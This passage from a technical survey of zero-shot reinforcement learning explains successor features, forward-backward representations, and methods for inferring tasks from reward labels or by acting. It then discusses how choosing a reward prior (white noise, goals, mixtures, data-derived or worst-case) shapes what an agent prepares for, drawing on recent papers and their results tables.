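| Stay in room 0 | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.33 |
| Walk to room 3 and stay | (1.12, 1.43) | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Walk to room 9 and stay | (1.12, −1.43) | −0.24 | 0.19 |

The regression reproduces the reward badly, predicting 0.17 in room 3 instead of 1 and −0.17 in room 9 instead of 0. But the predicted reward rises with every step towards room 3, so the same policy is best for both the predicted and the real reward.

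A usable agent needs a good policy for every set of weights. During training, one network therefore takes a weight vector z as an extra input and learns to act well for many sampled values of z. Choosing how to sample these values is difficult. When a task arrives, the agent uses the regression weights as z.

Two features are enough to reach any room in the ring, but not to represent every reward. If rooms 3 and 9 both give a reward of 1, their contributions to the regression cancel, and both weights are 0. The agent then has no reason to prefer one action to another, although it should walk to the closer of the two rooms.

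### Forward-backward representations

With successor features, someone has to choose the features or a way to learn them. Forward-backward (FB) representations learn them by modelling where policies lead. For a given policy, imagine a table M with a row for each current state and action and a column for each future state. Each entry is the discounted number of visits the agent can expect to make to that future state. The value of an action under any reward is then

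Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) r(s′)

With 1,000 states and four actions, this table has 4 million entries, and every policy has its own. FB approximates each entry from two short lists of numbers:

M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) × ρ(s′)

The forward list F summarises where the policy with input z leads from s, the backward list B describes s′ as a destination, and ρ(s′) is the share of the data in which s′ appears. With 50 numbers per list, F takes 200,000 numbers for one policy and B takes 50,000. A table built this way has low rank, so a few patterns generate all of its entries.

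Putting the approximation into the formula for Q gives Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · z_r, where z_r is the average of r(s′)B(s′) over the data. The agent sets z to z_r and takes the action with the highest value. To reach a particular state, it can use that state's B as z. The networks learn F and B by making their predictions consistent from one step to the next, meaning that the visits expected from the current state should equal the visit to the next state plus γ times the visits expected from there.

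Each method has an optimality theorem:

- If the agent has exact successor features and takes the best action for every z, its policy is optimal for any reward that is a weighted sum of the features φ.
- If the FB approximation is exact for every z, the agent's policy is optimal for any reward at all.

With d numbers per list, the second theorem's guarantee covers only rewards that are weighted sums of the d numbers in B. Both methods are therefore exact for a d-dimensional family of rewards and approximate for the rest. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes FB as able, in theory, to represent any reward function, but Touati and colleagues point out that an exact FB model of a continuous world needs infinitely long lists.

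In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) analyse when exact FB representations can exist. They also propose a variant that is simpler to train and improved zero-shot performance by 24 per cent on average across ten simulated domains.

The theorem also doesn't cover some aims, because no ordinary reward expresses them. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) gives an example with one state and two actions, where the aim is to use both actions equally often. For any fixed reward, some policy that always takes the same action is optimal, so FB may learn only policies of that kind. An FB agent may therefore be unable to spread its time evenly over states and actions, which many coverage rewards encourage.

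### Thirteen tasks and ten kinds of features

Touati and colleagues ran the first systematic test of these methods (published in 2022, revised in 2023). The 13 tasks were reaching goals in a maze and four tasks each for the walker, the quadruped and the cheetah (a two-legged runner). The agents learned from three ExORL datasets, which other agents had collected using RND, APS or Proto-RL. Each agent then received 10,000 reward labels for the robot tasks and the goal itself for the maze.

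The study compared FB with successor features built on ten kinds of features, measuring each against an agent trained on the task reward with the same data. FB averaged 81 per cent of that agent's score overall and 85 per cent on the RND data. Laplacian features came second, at 74 per cent. They are similar for consecutive states and different for states in general. In the ring of rooms, the main Laplacian features are the sine and cosine.

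Other features worked for some bodies but failed elsewhere. Those learned by guessing the agent's actions, as in the intrinsic curiosity module, did well with the walker and the cheetah but failed in the maze, where they described the state well but the tasks badly. Touati and colleagues explain that the maze agent's state is already its x and y position, so an encoder has little to add. But a weighted sum of x and y keeps rising in one direction until the agent hits a wall, so no weights can represent a goal in the middle.

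The percentages measure how well an agent used its data, not how good the data was, because the reference learned from the same data. Even the reference did badly on the quadruped tasks when trained on the Proto-RL data. APS did poorly as a zero-shot method, but the experience it collected was about as useful as RND's. All the environments were deterministic, so the results might differ in one with random events.

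### Predicting the next state may be enough

Later research suggests that FB's more complicated training is not essential. In *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) learn features by predicting the features of the next few states from the current state and the agent's actions. Behavioural foundation models are agents that can produce policies for many tasks without further training.

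Training on this prediction alone makes the features of different states increasingly alike, which shrinks the range of rewards they can represent. The method, RLDP, therefore adds a penalty that keeps the features varied. The table compares it with FB, with PSM (another method that models where policies lead) and with features from an untrained network. All used RND data and 512 features. Each score is out of 1,000 and is an average over four tasks, calculated from the paper's results.

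| Body | Untrained features | FB | PSM | RLDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 198 | 764 | 712 | 624 |
| Cheetah | 128 | 377 | 434 | 436 |
| Quadruped | 171 | 554 | 546 | 613 |
| Point mass | 183 | 610 | 629 | 671 |
| Average | 170 | 576 | 580 | 586 |

The three trained methods were within 2 per cent of each other on average, although FB was clearly better with the walker. Untrained features did badly with the quadruped here, but surprisingly well with it in the 2022 test. How well a set of features works evidently depends on the rest of the training set-up.

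RLDP had a clearer advantage on six datasets that covered a narrow range of behaviour, beating all the other methods on five of them. Jajoo and colleagues attribute this to FB learning features using its own estimates for actions that may be missing from the data, while RLDP learns them only from recorded actions and their results.

### A simulated human body

Walkers and cheetahs are simple compared with a human body. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) trained a model, Meta Motivo, to control a simulated humanoid with 358 numbers in its state and 69 in each action. The humanoid falls over so easily that exploration rarely produces useful experience. When the data covers too little, FB tends to learn only a few policies, which are poor at the tasks people care about.

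Their remedy uses about 29 hours of recorded human movement. Averaging B over the states in a recording gives a z for that movement. A second network learns to distinguish the recorded states from those the agent visits when it follows the same z. The agent trains on the usual FB objective plus a reward for visiting states that are hard to distinguish from the recorded ones.

On 45 new reward functions, Meta Motivo achieved 61 per cent of the score of agents trained separately on each one, and a larger version achieved 72 per cent. For each task, labelling stored states with the reward formula took about seven seconds and finding z took three. Human judges thought Meta Motivo and the separately trained agents succeeded at the reward tasks about equally often. They found Meta Motivo's movements more human-like in 83 per cent of comparisons, and the separately trained agent's in 4 per cent.

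The recordings have no task labels, but they show the agent how people move, so the added reward is not purely intrinsic. They also influence which tasks the agent does well. Tirinzoni and colleagues report that it struggles with movements very different from those recorded, such as movements on the ground. It senses only its own body, so it cannot handle objects or find its way around. *OMG* (2026) similarly describes Meta Motivo and BFM-Zero, another humanoid model, as operating close to low-level movement.

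### Working out the task from labelled states

An agent may have learned a good policy for a task and still fail to select it. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) traces some of these failures to the regression that turns reward labels into z. Least squares minimises the error over all the labelled states, so if only a few have a high reward, the regression may fit the many unimportant states well but get these few wrong.

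Tu and colleagues prove that the loss from using a fitted reward is at most the product of two errors, one in the reward and one in where the resulting policy takes the agent. So the loss is 0 if either error is 0. In the ring with the goal in room 3, the fitted reward is wrong but still leads to the right policy.

Their method, BLS, starts from the least-squares answer and divides the labelled states into a high-reward group and a low-reward group. It then adjusts z to minimise

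log Σ_high exp(−φ(s) · z) + log Σ_low exp(φ(s) · z) + λ × (average squared change in predicted reward)

The first term raises the lowest predictions in the high-reward group, and the second lowers the highest predictions in the low-reward group. The third keeps all predictions close to those of the regression. The adjustment takes about a second and leaves the agent's networks unchanged.

On nine navigation and object-handling tasks, BLS raised FB's average success rate from 40.8 to 44.8 per cent. Across five kinds of features, the average rose from 28.7 to 35.1 per cent. These rates are still low, and FB with BLS succeeded only 3.1 per cent of the time on a task with two cubes. The best λ also depends on the task. It is small when rewards are rare and large when most states give some reward, so the user needs to know something about the reward to choose it.

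One experiment shows a practical cost of covering more rewards. Tu and colleagues varied the number of features for a four-legged robot in a maze without changing the number of reward labels:

| Features | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, success (%) | 70.9 | 74.3 | 59.2 | 25.3 | 9.2 | 22.0 |
| BLS, success (%) | 84.7 | 87.7 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 79.6 | 82.7 |

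In theory, adding features extends the optimality guarantee to more rewards. But with least squares, going from 50 features to 500 ruined the agent's performance.

A different correction estimates how often each policy would visit the recorded states, then picks the z with the highest estimated return. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a trained FB model already contains the visit ratios this requires. In Tu and colleagues' comparison, this method raised success on the "scene" task from 7.6 to 33.5 per cent, but its average over the nine tasks was slightly below that of least squares.

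### When the agent must find the reward by acting

So far, the agent has received its reward labels before it acts. If the reward is a user's reaction, say, nobody can label a stored dataset in advance, and the agent has to try things and see what it earns. Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, let it use its existing policies to do this. At each step the agent estimates the weights, ŵ, from the rewards so far and picks the z with the highest

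ψ(s, z) · ŵ + β√(ψ(s, z)ᵀ V⁻¹ ψ(s, z)), where V = λI + Σ φφᵀ

The first term is the agent's estimate of the policy's return. The second is the elliptical bonus, used earlier to reward unfamiliar situations and applied here to everything the policy is likely to encounter. It is large when the policy leads to combinations of features for which the agent has little reward data. As the agent gathers rewards, V grows, the bonus shrinks and the agent settles on one policy.

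Rupf and colleagues tested this with FB on four tasks each for the walker, cheetah and quadruped. Within five episodes, or 5,000 steps, the agent matched a policy chosen using 50,000 labelled states. For a version that changes z only between episodes, they also prove that the total shortfall over n episodes grows no faster than about d√n, where d is the number of features. The average shortfall per episode therefore tends to 0 as n grows, but the bound is weaker with more features. The proof assumes exact successor features and a reward that is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise.

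The robot tasks provide graded rewards, so the agent learns something from almost every step. A reward in a single distant place would be harder to find. Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, propose a similar method and test it in a nine-by-nine grid. They point out that exploring with the model's own policies avoids wasted effort. For example, if the model's features cover position but not speed, the agent does not need to try different speeds.

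### The same reward in a different place

In all these tests, the reward is new but the body and the environment are the same as in training. Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) show in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* that ordinary FB fails when the environment varies in ways the agent can't see. If the door out of a room is on the left in half the training data and on the right in the other half, FB learns an average of where each action leads, and the policy it derives from this average may be bad in both versions of the room. In two kinds of maze, FB did no better than random actions, even on layouts from its training data.

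Their first remedy, Belief-FB, gives the agent a short recording of random movement in the new environment, without rewards. A network summarises the recording, and the summary becomes an extra input to F. Rotation-FB also gives each environment its own region of z values, so that policies for different environments interfere less. A third agent received a label for each training environment instead of a recording. These are the scores in environments that were not in the training data:

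| Change | FB | Environment label | Belief-FB | Rotation-FB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New room layouts | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| New mazes | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| New wind directions | 250 | 50 | 550 | 640 |
| Lower friction | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The agent with labels scored 0.90 or more on familiar layouts, mazes and levels of friction, but failed almost completely on new ones. Rotation-FB did much better on new mazes, but its score fell from 0.88 on familiar mazes to 0.55 on new ones. Each test changed only one aspect of the environment, such as the position of the walls or the direction of the wind. Bobrin and colleagues acknowledge that they tried few kinds of change, and that random movement may reveal too little about a more complicated environment.

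Researchers have also begun to work on transfer between bodies, as in *CrossBFM* (2026), which trains a single space of behaviours for several humanoids. Robots that follow instructions instead of maximising a given reward have been tested more broadly. *π0.7* (2026) describes a model that followed sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms it had never seen. It also folded shirts with a robot body it had never seen do the task, about as well as people operating that robot remotely for the first time. These results are much stronger evidence of generality across places and bodies, but they don't show that the model could maximise an arbitrary reward.

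## Which rewards should an agent prepare for before its task is known?

A zero-shot agent turns a new reward into a short list of d numbers, z, and follows the policy it has learned for that z. Bagot and colleagues point out that this always loses information, because a reward function can hold more than d numbers can. Many different rewards therefore end up with the same z, and the agent treats them alike. Which rewards should share a z depends on which ones the agent is likely to face. To choose well, its designer needs a reward prior, a probability distribution over the rewards people may later ask for.

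### Three goals and two policies

Suppose a robot will have to wait in room A, B or C. It gets a reward of 1 in the right room and 0 elsewhere, but it has space for only two policies. The designer thinks the goal will be A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.2. The robot should then learn to go to A and to B, which gives it an average reward of 0.8, though it gets nothing when the goal is C. If the probabilities of A and C were swapped, the same robot would average 0.5, and it should have learned B and C instead. No two policies can do all three goals perfectly, because the robot's success rates on them add up to at most 2.

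Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, writes the general problem as choosing an encoding Φ and a set of policies to maximise

J = E[return of policy π_z on reward r], with r drawn from β and z = Φ(r)

where β is the prior. Researchers already report this average when they test an agent on several tasks, except that the test tasks take the place of β. The prior matters because the agent can't store a separate policy for every reward.

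Once Φ is fixed, the best policy for each z is the one that is optimal for the average of the rewards that share that z. This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, so its average return over those rewards equals its return on their average. In the example, B and C might share a policy. Given that the goal is one of the two, their average reward is 0.6 in B and 0.4 in C, so the robot should go straight to B and stay there. Tossing a coin between the rooms would earn 0.5. An agent that maximises average performance therefore has no reason to hedge, however unsure it is which of the merged rewards it faces.

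Some methods don't name a prior, but their designers' choices still act as one. Touati and colleagues think some prior is probably unavoidable in large problems. They describe a forward-backward (FB) agent that sees images but whose backward network receives only the agent's position. This agent can prepare for any reward that depends only on position. Other methods train on randomly drawn rewards, which *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* calls "pseudo reward-free" training because the agent maximises rewards that carry no information about the later tasks.

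### Four priors that assume little

Ollivier sets out four priors for a designer who knows nothing about the tasks. All of them use ρ(s), the share of the recorded data in which state s appears.

Under the white noise prior, the probability of a reward function is proportional to

exp(−½ Σ ρ(s) r(s)²)

The reward in each state is then drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/ρ(s), so a map of the rewards would look like static.

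The Dirichlet prior favours smooth rewards. It replaces the sum in the exponent with

average of (r(s) − r(s′))² + α × average of r(s)²

where s and s′ are consecutive states in the data and α is a small constant. A map of this reward would look like rolling hills. The smoothness follows the agent's movements, so two cells on opposite sides of a wall can still have very different rewards.

The two differ, for example, when an agent walks up and down a corridor of four cells, making each of the six possible moves equally often. White noise gives the rewards (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0) the same probability. With α = 0.1, the Dirichlet expression is 0.38 for the first and 1.05 for the second, so the first is 1.4 times as likely as the second.

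The single-goal prior draws one state s* from the data and places a reward of 1/ρ(s*) there and 0 everywhere else. The factor 1/ρ keeps the average reward at 1. Without it, the value of every policy would shrink to 0 in a continuous world, where an agent almost never reaches any exact point.

The scattered-goal prior uses k pins with random weights, some of them negative:

r(s) = c Σᵢ wᵢ/ρ(sᵢ*) × [1 if s = sᵢ*, otherwise 0]

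If the weights are drawn from a standard normal distribution and c is 1/√k, this prior approaches white noise as k grows. With one pin of weight 1, it reduces to the single-goal prior.

A designer who expected only single goals would not need this method, because the agent could use the goal itself as z. Ollivier includes the goal priors so that designers can mix them with the other priors. The agent can learn informative features from the priors even though they contain no information about how the world works, because it scores its features by how much reward its policies can collect.

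### The prior behind successor features

An agent with successor features acts on a fitted reward, z · φ(s). Ollivier proves that this is the best it can do with those features if the prior over rewards is white noise. The fit always leaves an error, but under white noise z carries no information about that error, which averages to 0 in every state. The average of all the rewards that share a z is therefore exactly z · φ(s). Using successor features in the usual way thus amounts to assuming a white-noise prior.

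The argument does not hold when every task is a single goal. Fitting rewards to x and y coordinates failed in Touati and colleagues' maze, but the z computed from those coordinates identifies a single goal exactly. An agent that had learned to walk to the matching place for each z could reach every goal with the same two features.

The theorem also gives a reason to train FB's policies on the reward that its backward features can express, instead of taking them directly from the forward network. The two approaches agree only if the forward network is perfect. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, trained FB's policies this way for a different reason, to treat all their methods alike, and found it helped slightly.

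### A diversity method that maximises average performance

Successor features leave open where the features come from. Hansen, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features*, wrote that without a task reward, the designer needs a strong bias towards features that matter for any "reasonable" task. They chose to represent what the agent can control. Their method, VISR, combines successor features with the idea behind DIAYN, which rewards skills that a classifier can recognise. It repeats three steps:

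1. Draw a random direction z of length 1.
2. Train the policy for z to maximise φ(s) · z.
3. Change the features to raise φ(s) · z in the states which that policy visits.

The classifier's probability for z in state s is proportional to exp(φ(s) · z). This is a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the equivalent of a bell curve on a sphere. Its logarithm is φ(s) · z plus a constant, so the reward for being recognisable has the same form as the task rewards used with successor features.

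Hansen and colleagues tested VISR on 57 Atari games. The agent played for 250 million steps without access to the score, then for 100,000 steps with access, and reached human level in 12 games. *APS*, its successor, attributes VISR's limits to inefficient exploration.

Nothing in VISR's design refers to average performance on later tasks. But Ollivier shows that with a white noise prior, the objective J becomes

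J = 1/(1 − γ) × E[φ(s) · z]

where s comes from the occupancy measure of the policy for z, and z comes from a bell curve whose covariance is the inverse of the features' covariance. VISR's second and third steps increase this same quantity. The only difference is one of scale, because VISR fixes the lengths of z and φ(s) at 1 instead of matching z to the features' covariance. VISR therefore almost maximises average performance under white noise, and the von Mises–Fisher distribution, which looked like a mathematical convenience, turns out to have a justification. A designer who chooses this kind of diversity to avoid guessing at the tasks has in effect guessed white noise.

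### Checking two rooms and ignoring eight

White noise leads to odd features, and Ollivier explains why with an agent that has only one. Suppose there are ten rooms, and the agent can go to any of them and stay, with travel time too short to matter. The reward in each room is an independent draw with mean 0 and variance 1. The agent's feature is a number aᵢ for each room, and z depends only on the weighted sum Σ aᵢrᵢ. If the sum is positive, the agent should go to the room with the largest a. If it is negative, the agent should go to the room with the smallest. Its average reward works out at

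0.40 × (largest a − smallest a) / √(Σ aᵢ²)

A non-zero value in any other room only increases the denominator, so the best feature has equal and opposite values in two rooms and is 0 in the other eight.

| What the feature measures | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Total reward in rooms 1–5 minus total in rooms 6–10 | 0.25 |
| A sum with weights rising evenly from room 1 to room 10 | 0.40 |
| Reward in room 1 minus reward in room 10 | 0.56 |
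| No limit: the reward in every room | 1.54 |

The best agent with one feature thus compares the rewards in two rooms, goes to the better one and ignores the rewards in all the others. Training pushes the feature towards this result by raising it in the room the agent visits when z is positive and lowering it in the room the agent visits when z is negative. The two extreme rooms therefore become more extreme, which Ollivier compares to the rich getting richer. The result also holds approximately in ordinary environments if the agent can reach every state and stay there, and if γ is close to 1, because travel then takes up only a small share of the discounted time.

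When the task is to reach a single goal, such an agent could learn to reach only three of the ten possible goals, which are the two rooms it checks and one of the eight it ignores. z is 0 for all eight ignored rooms, so the agent can only guess which one holds the goal. The feature with evenly rising weights is worse under white noise, but it gives each goal a different z, so an agent using it could learn to reach all ten.

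Ollivier shows that smoother rewards don't produce smoother features, because the same analysis applies to every Gaussian prior, including the Dirichlet prior. Smoothness changes only which two rooms the agent checks. If the rewards in two rooms have a correlation of c, going to the better one earns √((1 − c)/π) on average, which is 0.56 when c is 0 but only 0.18 when c is 0.9. Under a smooth prior, neighbouring rooms have highly correlated rewards, so checking two of them gains little. The agent instead picks two rooms that are far apart and still ignores the others. By contrast, a reward in a single unknown place forces the features to respond everywhere, because the agent would miss a reward anywhere they didn't.

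For this reason, Ollivier suggests mixing priors. J is an average over rewards, so the J of a mixture is the weighted average of the separate Js, and a designer can train on the mixture by alternating steps between, say, white-noise and single-goal rewards. Ollivier says it is unclear how much mixing would reduce the problem.

Another remedy is to subtract a penalty for variance, so that the agent avoids doing very badly on some rewards. If an agent spends a share dᵢ of its time in room i whatever the reward, the variance of its average reward is Σ dᵢ². That is 1 if it stays in one room, 0.5 if it divides its time equally between two and 0.1 if it divides it equally among all ten. The penalty therefore makes the agent spread out its time, but lowers its average reward somewhat. Ollivier has no simple way to add the penalty to a VISR-like algorithm, because the occupancy follows from the policy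 and can't be adjusted directly. He expects it to be easier in FB.

Narrow features are the correct answer to the problem as Ollivier states it, so a designer who dislikes them must have other tasks in mind. Ollivier also assumes that the agent knows the reward exactly and never practises. If the agent has to discover the reward by acting, a policy that goes to one room and stays there is a poor way to explore the others.

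### Rewards from random functions

Frans, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*, tested a mixed prior in practice. Each training reward comes with equal probability from one of three families:

- A goal reward is −1 at every step until the agent reaches a state drawn from the data.
- A linear reward is a weighted sum of the numbers that describe the state, with random weights, about nine-tenths of which are set to 0.
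- A network reward is the output of a small neural network with random weights, limited to between −1 and 1.

Goal rewards change abruptly from one state to the next, linear rewards change gradually, and network rewards are in between. The method, functional reward encoding (FRE), trains an encoder to turn 32 states and their rewards into z. A second network uses z to predict the reward in eight other states, while a penalty limits how much information z can carry. After the encoder is trained, the agent learns a policy for each z from stored data. Because the encoder is a neural network rather than a regression, it isn't restricted to rewards that are weighted sums of features.

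This encoder would fail on white-noise rewards, because the rewards in 32 states would give no information about rewards in other states. Frans and colleagues make the same point about completely random functions, and they choose functions with enough structure to compress.

The tests used a four-legged robot in a maze, the walker and cheetah, and a robot arm in a kitchen. On a scale from 0 to 100, FRE averaged 57, FB 24 and successor features 18. FRE used 32 reward labels per task, while the other two used 5,120. Much of the gap came from goal-reaching tasks and the kitchen, where FRE scored 66 and FB 3. FB did better on tasks that required moving at a set speed, scoring 64 to FRE's 34 with the walker and 51 to FRE's 20 with the cheetah.

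These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the prior, because FB and successor features also used a different learning algorithm from FRE. For the walker and cheetah, Frans and colleagues also gave FRE's encoder direct readings of quantities that the test rewards depend on, such as speed.

Their most useful experiment for choosing a prior changed only the families of training rewards. All the agents had the same amount of training in the maze:

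| Test tasks | Goals only | Linear only | Networks only | Goals and linear | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 66.0 | 6.0 | 24.0 | 54.0 | 48.8 |
| Move in a given direction | 6.6 | 55.5 | −6.6 | 67.1 | 55.2 |
| Random smooth rewards | 23.5 | 14.4 | 18.5 | 10.7 | 21.3 |
| Follow a path | 8.3 | 50.5 | 65.4 | 55.8 | 63.8 |
| Average | 26.1 | 31.6 | 25.3 | 46.9 | 47.3 |

Training on goals alone gave the best results on goals and nearly the worst on directions and paths. Mixtures that included both goals and linear rewards had by far the highest averages, which supports Ollivier's advice. But adding networks to goals and linear rewards raised the average by only 0.4 points, well within the variation between runs. It improved results on paths and random rewards but worsened them on goals and directions. The averages also depend on the choice to weight the four kinds of test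 equally.

Frans and colleagues call their prior over reward functions "somewhat ad hoc" and say they don't know whether an optimal, general choice exists. They suggest that a designer who knows something about the tasks add a family of reward functions that matches them, such as random functions of position or speed alone.

### Tasks drawn from recorded behaviour

A designer can look at what the agent's data contains instead of inventing rewards. Agents with successor features or forward-backward (FB) representations usually train on task vectors z drawn evenly from all directions. Bendib and colleagues argue that most of these directions make poor training tasks because every policy scores about the same on them.

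They measure this with the variance of the return across policies. Let ψ be a policy's discounted sum of features, so that its return on task z is ψ · z. The derivation has three steps:

1. For a fixed z, the variance of ψ · z across policies is zᵀΣz, where Σ is the covariance matrix of ψ.
2. If z is a random direction of length 1, its d squared components add up to 1, so each averages 1/d. The product of two different components averages 0, because either sign is equally likely.
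3. Averaging zᵀΣz over all directions therefore leaves only the diagonal of Σ, divided by d.

The diagonal of a matrix has the same sum as its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λ_d, so

average variance = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d) / d

In a two-dimensional example, four policies have ψ equal to (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The variance is 2 along the first feature and 0.5 along the second, so the average variance is (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25. The variance is also 1.25 for a task halfway between the two features, where the four returns are 1.41, −1.41, 0.71 and −0.71. Adding 48 features that are the same under all four policies lowers the average variance to 2.5/50 = 0.05, and the agent then has much more trouble telling good policies from bad ones.

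Bendib and colleagues conclude that the variance tends to 0 as d grows, provided that each new feature eventually adds almost no variance. They justify this condition by noting that adding features doesn't make the environment more complicated. However, the formula gives the variance in absolute terms, and multiplying every reward by √d would cancel the division by d. The argument therefore also requires that the noise in training not grow with the rewards.

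Their alternative takes short stretches of recorded behaviour, sums the discounted features along each one and scales the result to length 1. Of all task vectors of that length, this is the one on which the stretch scores highest. The behaviour doesn't have to be good at anything, because it is used only to identify something the agent can do. The method fits a smooth distribution to 10,000 of these vectors and draws training tasks from it.

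In tests with the walker, cheetah and quadruped, this raised zero-shot scores by 20 per cent on average. It did better than even sampling in 13 of 15 comparisons and about as well in the other two. One experiment compared different ways of drawing tasks:

| Source of training tasks | Cheetah | Walker | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| All directions equally | 464 | 560 | 634 |
| Whole recorded episodes | 482 | 488 | 421 |
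| Short stretches | 512 | 579 | 678 |
| Smooth distribution fitted to short stretches | 579 | 611 | 704 |

Using whole episodes worked badly for the quadruped. According to Bendib and colleagues, it seldom recovers from a failure, so failure dominates the sums over each episode. The results therefore depend on what is extracted from the data as well as on the data itself.

With even sampling, scores dropped sharply beyond about 100 features, and for the walker and cheetah they fell almost to failure at 750 and above. With tasks from the data, scores stayed fairly stable up to 1,000 features. Jajoo and colleagues' FB agent did well with the walker using 512 features, so other parts of the training must also affect whether scores collapse.

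Mixing evenly drawn tasks back in lowered scores for almost every method, although mixing had helped in Frans and colleagues' maze. The results are compatible because goals and linear rewards each resembled some of the maze tests, whereas most random directions resemble neither the tests nor anything the robot can do. Mixing seems to help when each part of the mixture covers tasks that will come up.

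The main objection to this prior is that it inherits the limits of the data. If the recordings contain few jumps, few training tasks will involve jumping, even if the robot could jump well. Bendib and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their method still can't handle rewards outside the span of the features and was tested only on movement. In their main tests, the data came from an agent exploring with random network distillation, so that agent's novelty reward determined both what the later agent saw and which tasks it prepared for. The 20 per cent gain may come partly from testing on tasks such as walking and running, which are close to what such data contains.

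### Preparing for the worst reward

A designer who distrusts every prior can prepare for the worst case instead. Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering a set of policies for the worst case reward*, let the agent store several policies and pick the best one when the reward arrives. They look for the set that maximises

min over w of [max over i of ψᵢ · w]

where ψᵢ holds the discounted average features of policy i, and w can be any list of reward weights with length at most 1. Their algorithm finds the reward on which the current set does worst, trains a policy for that reward, adds it to the set and repeats until a new policy no longer helps.

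Suppose the two features are the shares of time that a lamp and a radio are on. The robot can run both, giving (0.8, 0.6), only the radio, (0, 0.6), or only the lamp, (0.8, 0). If the algorithm starts with the first policy, the worst reward penalises both devices, and the score is −1. The best policy for that reward runs only the radio. With these two policies in the set, the worst reward penalises only the radio, and the score is −0.6. Adding the lamp policy raises the score to −0.48, and the algorithm stops.

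Each added policy improves the worst case, and the policies differ from one another even without a reward for diversity. In Zahavy and colleagues' tests, the policies took different routes through a grid and made simulated robots move in distinct ways.

However, a robot that ignored the reward and chose at random, picking the lamp 36 per cent of the time and the radio otherwise, would also guarantee −0.48. The stored set does better only on rewards other than the worst one, and the worst-case objective doesn't count those.

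Preparing for the average case and preparing for the worst case can require opposite behaviour. Zahavy and colleagues note that a single policy for the worst case spreads its time as evenly as it can over the states, whereas Ollivier's policies for the average case each head for one place. In the example with three rooms, the robot that learned to go to A and to B averaged 0.8 but always failed at C. If it replaced the second policy with a coin toss between B and C, it would average 0.75 and succeed at least half the time whatever the goal. The lower average is worth accepting if a complete failure would do serious harm, but not if the robot will do thousands of small tasks whose results add up.

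A designer who prepares an agent for the worst case doesn't have to assign a probability to each reward, but must still choose which rewards are possible and how to score failure. Zahavy and colleagues assume that every reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights of limited total size, and changing that limit can change the resulting set of policies. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine's worst-case theorem, which favours skills that maximise mutual information, also includes a penalty for changing the agent's behaviour after it learns the reward.

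### What could settle the choice?

Theory alone is unlikely to show which method is best. *A Unified Framework* divides a zero-shot agent's shortfall into errors from choosing among the learned policies, from encoding the reward and from imperfect learning. It calculates each part exactly in a grid of 104 cells, where the methods' total errors were similar but came from different sources.

A better test would keep the data, features and learning algorithm the same, change only the prior, and score each agent separately on several kinds of task chosen by someone who designed none of the priors. Frans and colleagues' maze experiment comes closest, but it covers one robot in one maze, and the same people chose the training rewards and the tests. Repeating it with data from different exploration methods would also show how much a behaviour-based prior depends on who or what explored.

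Even if scores like these were perfectly accurate, choosing which rewards to train on would also require knowing how often each kind of task comes up. Suppose the later tasks in the maze are all goals or paths. Training on goals alone scores 66.0 on goals and 8.3 on paths, while training on all three families scores 48.8 on goals and 63.8 on paths. Training on goals alone is better on average only if more than about 76 per cent of the tasks are goals. Records of what people ask robots to do, or a language model trained on many such requests, could be used to estimate the actual share of each task.

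## Can designers or language models supply the goals instead?

Most states an agent could seek out are of no interest to anyone. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, give the example of an agent that keeps rearranging the furniture in a house. Each new arrangement earns a novelty reward, but hardly any are worth learning to produce. People explore more selectively. In an unfamiliar video game, they expect keys to open doors and snakes to be dangerous, and they explore much less effectively when researchers remove these familiar meanings.

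An agent that starts from nothing has no such expectations, so its knowledge of what matters has to come from elsewhere. Designers can supply it by writing tasks, and a language model can supply some of it from the human writing it was trained on.

### Billions of tasks from one set of rules

A designer who doesn't know which tasks will come up can train an agent on an enormous number of them. DeepMind took this approach with XLand, a simulated 3D world that Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*. A program assembles each task from a landscape with movable objects, a goal for each player and a policy for every player except the one being trained. The goals combine simple statements about whether one thing is near, on, holding or seeing another. In hide and seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the other, whose goal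 is to stay out of sight.

The agent receives its goal as an input and earns a reward of 1 for every step on which the goal is satisfied, up to 900 per episode. These rewards are extrinsic, but nobody has to write each one separately.

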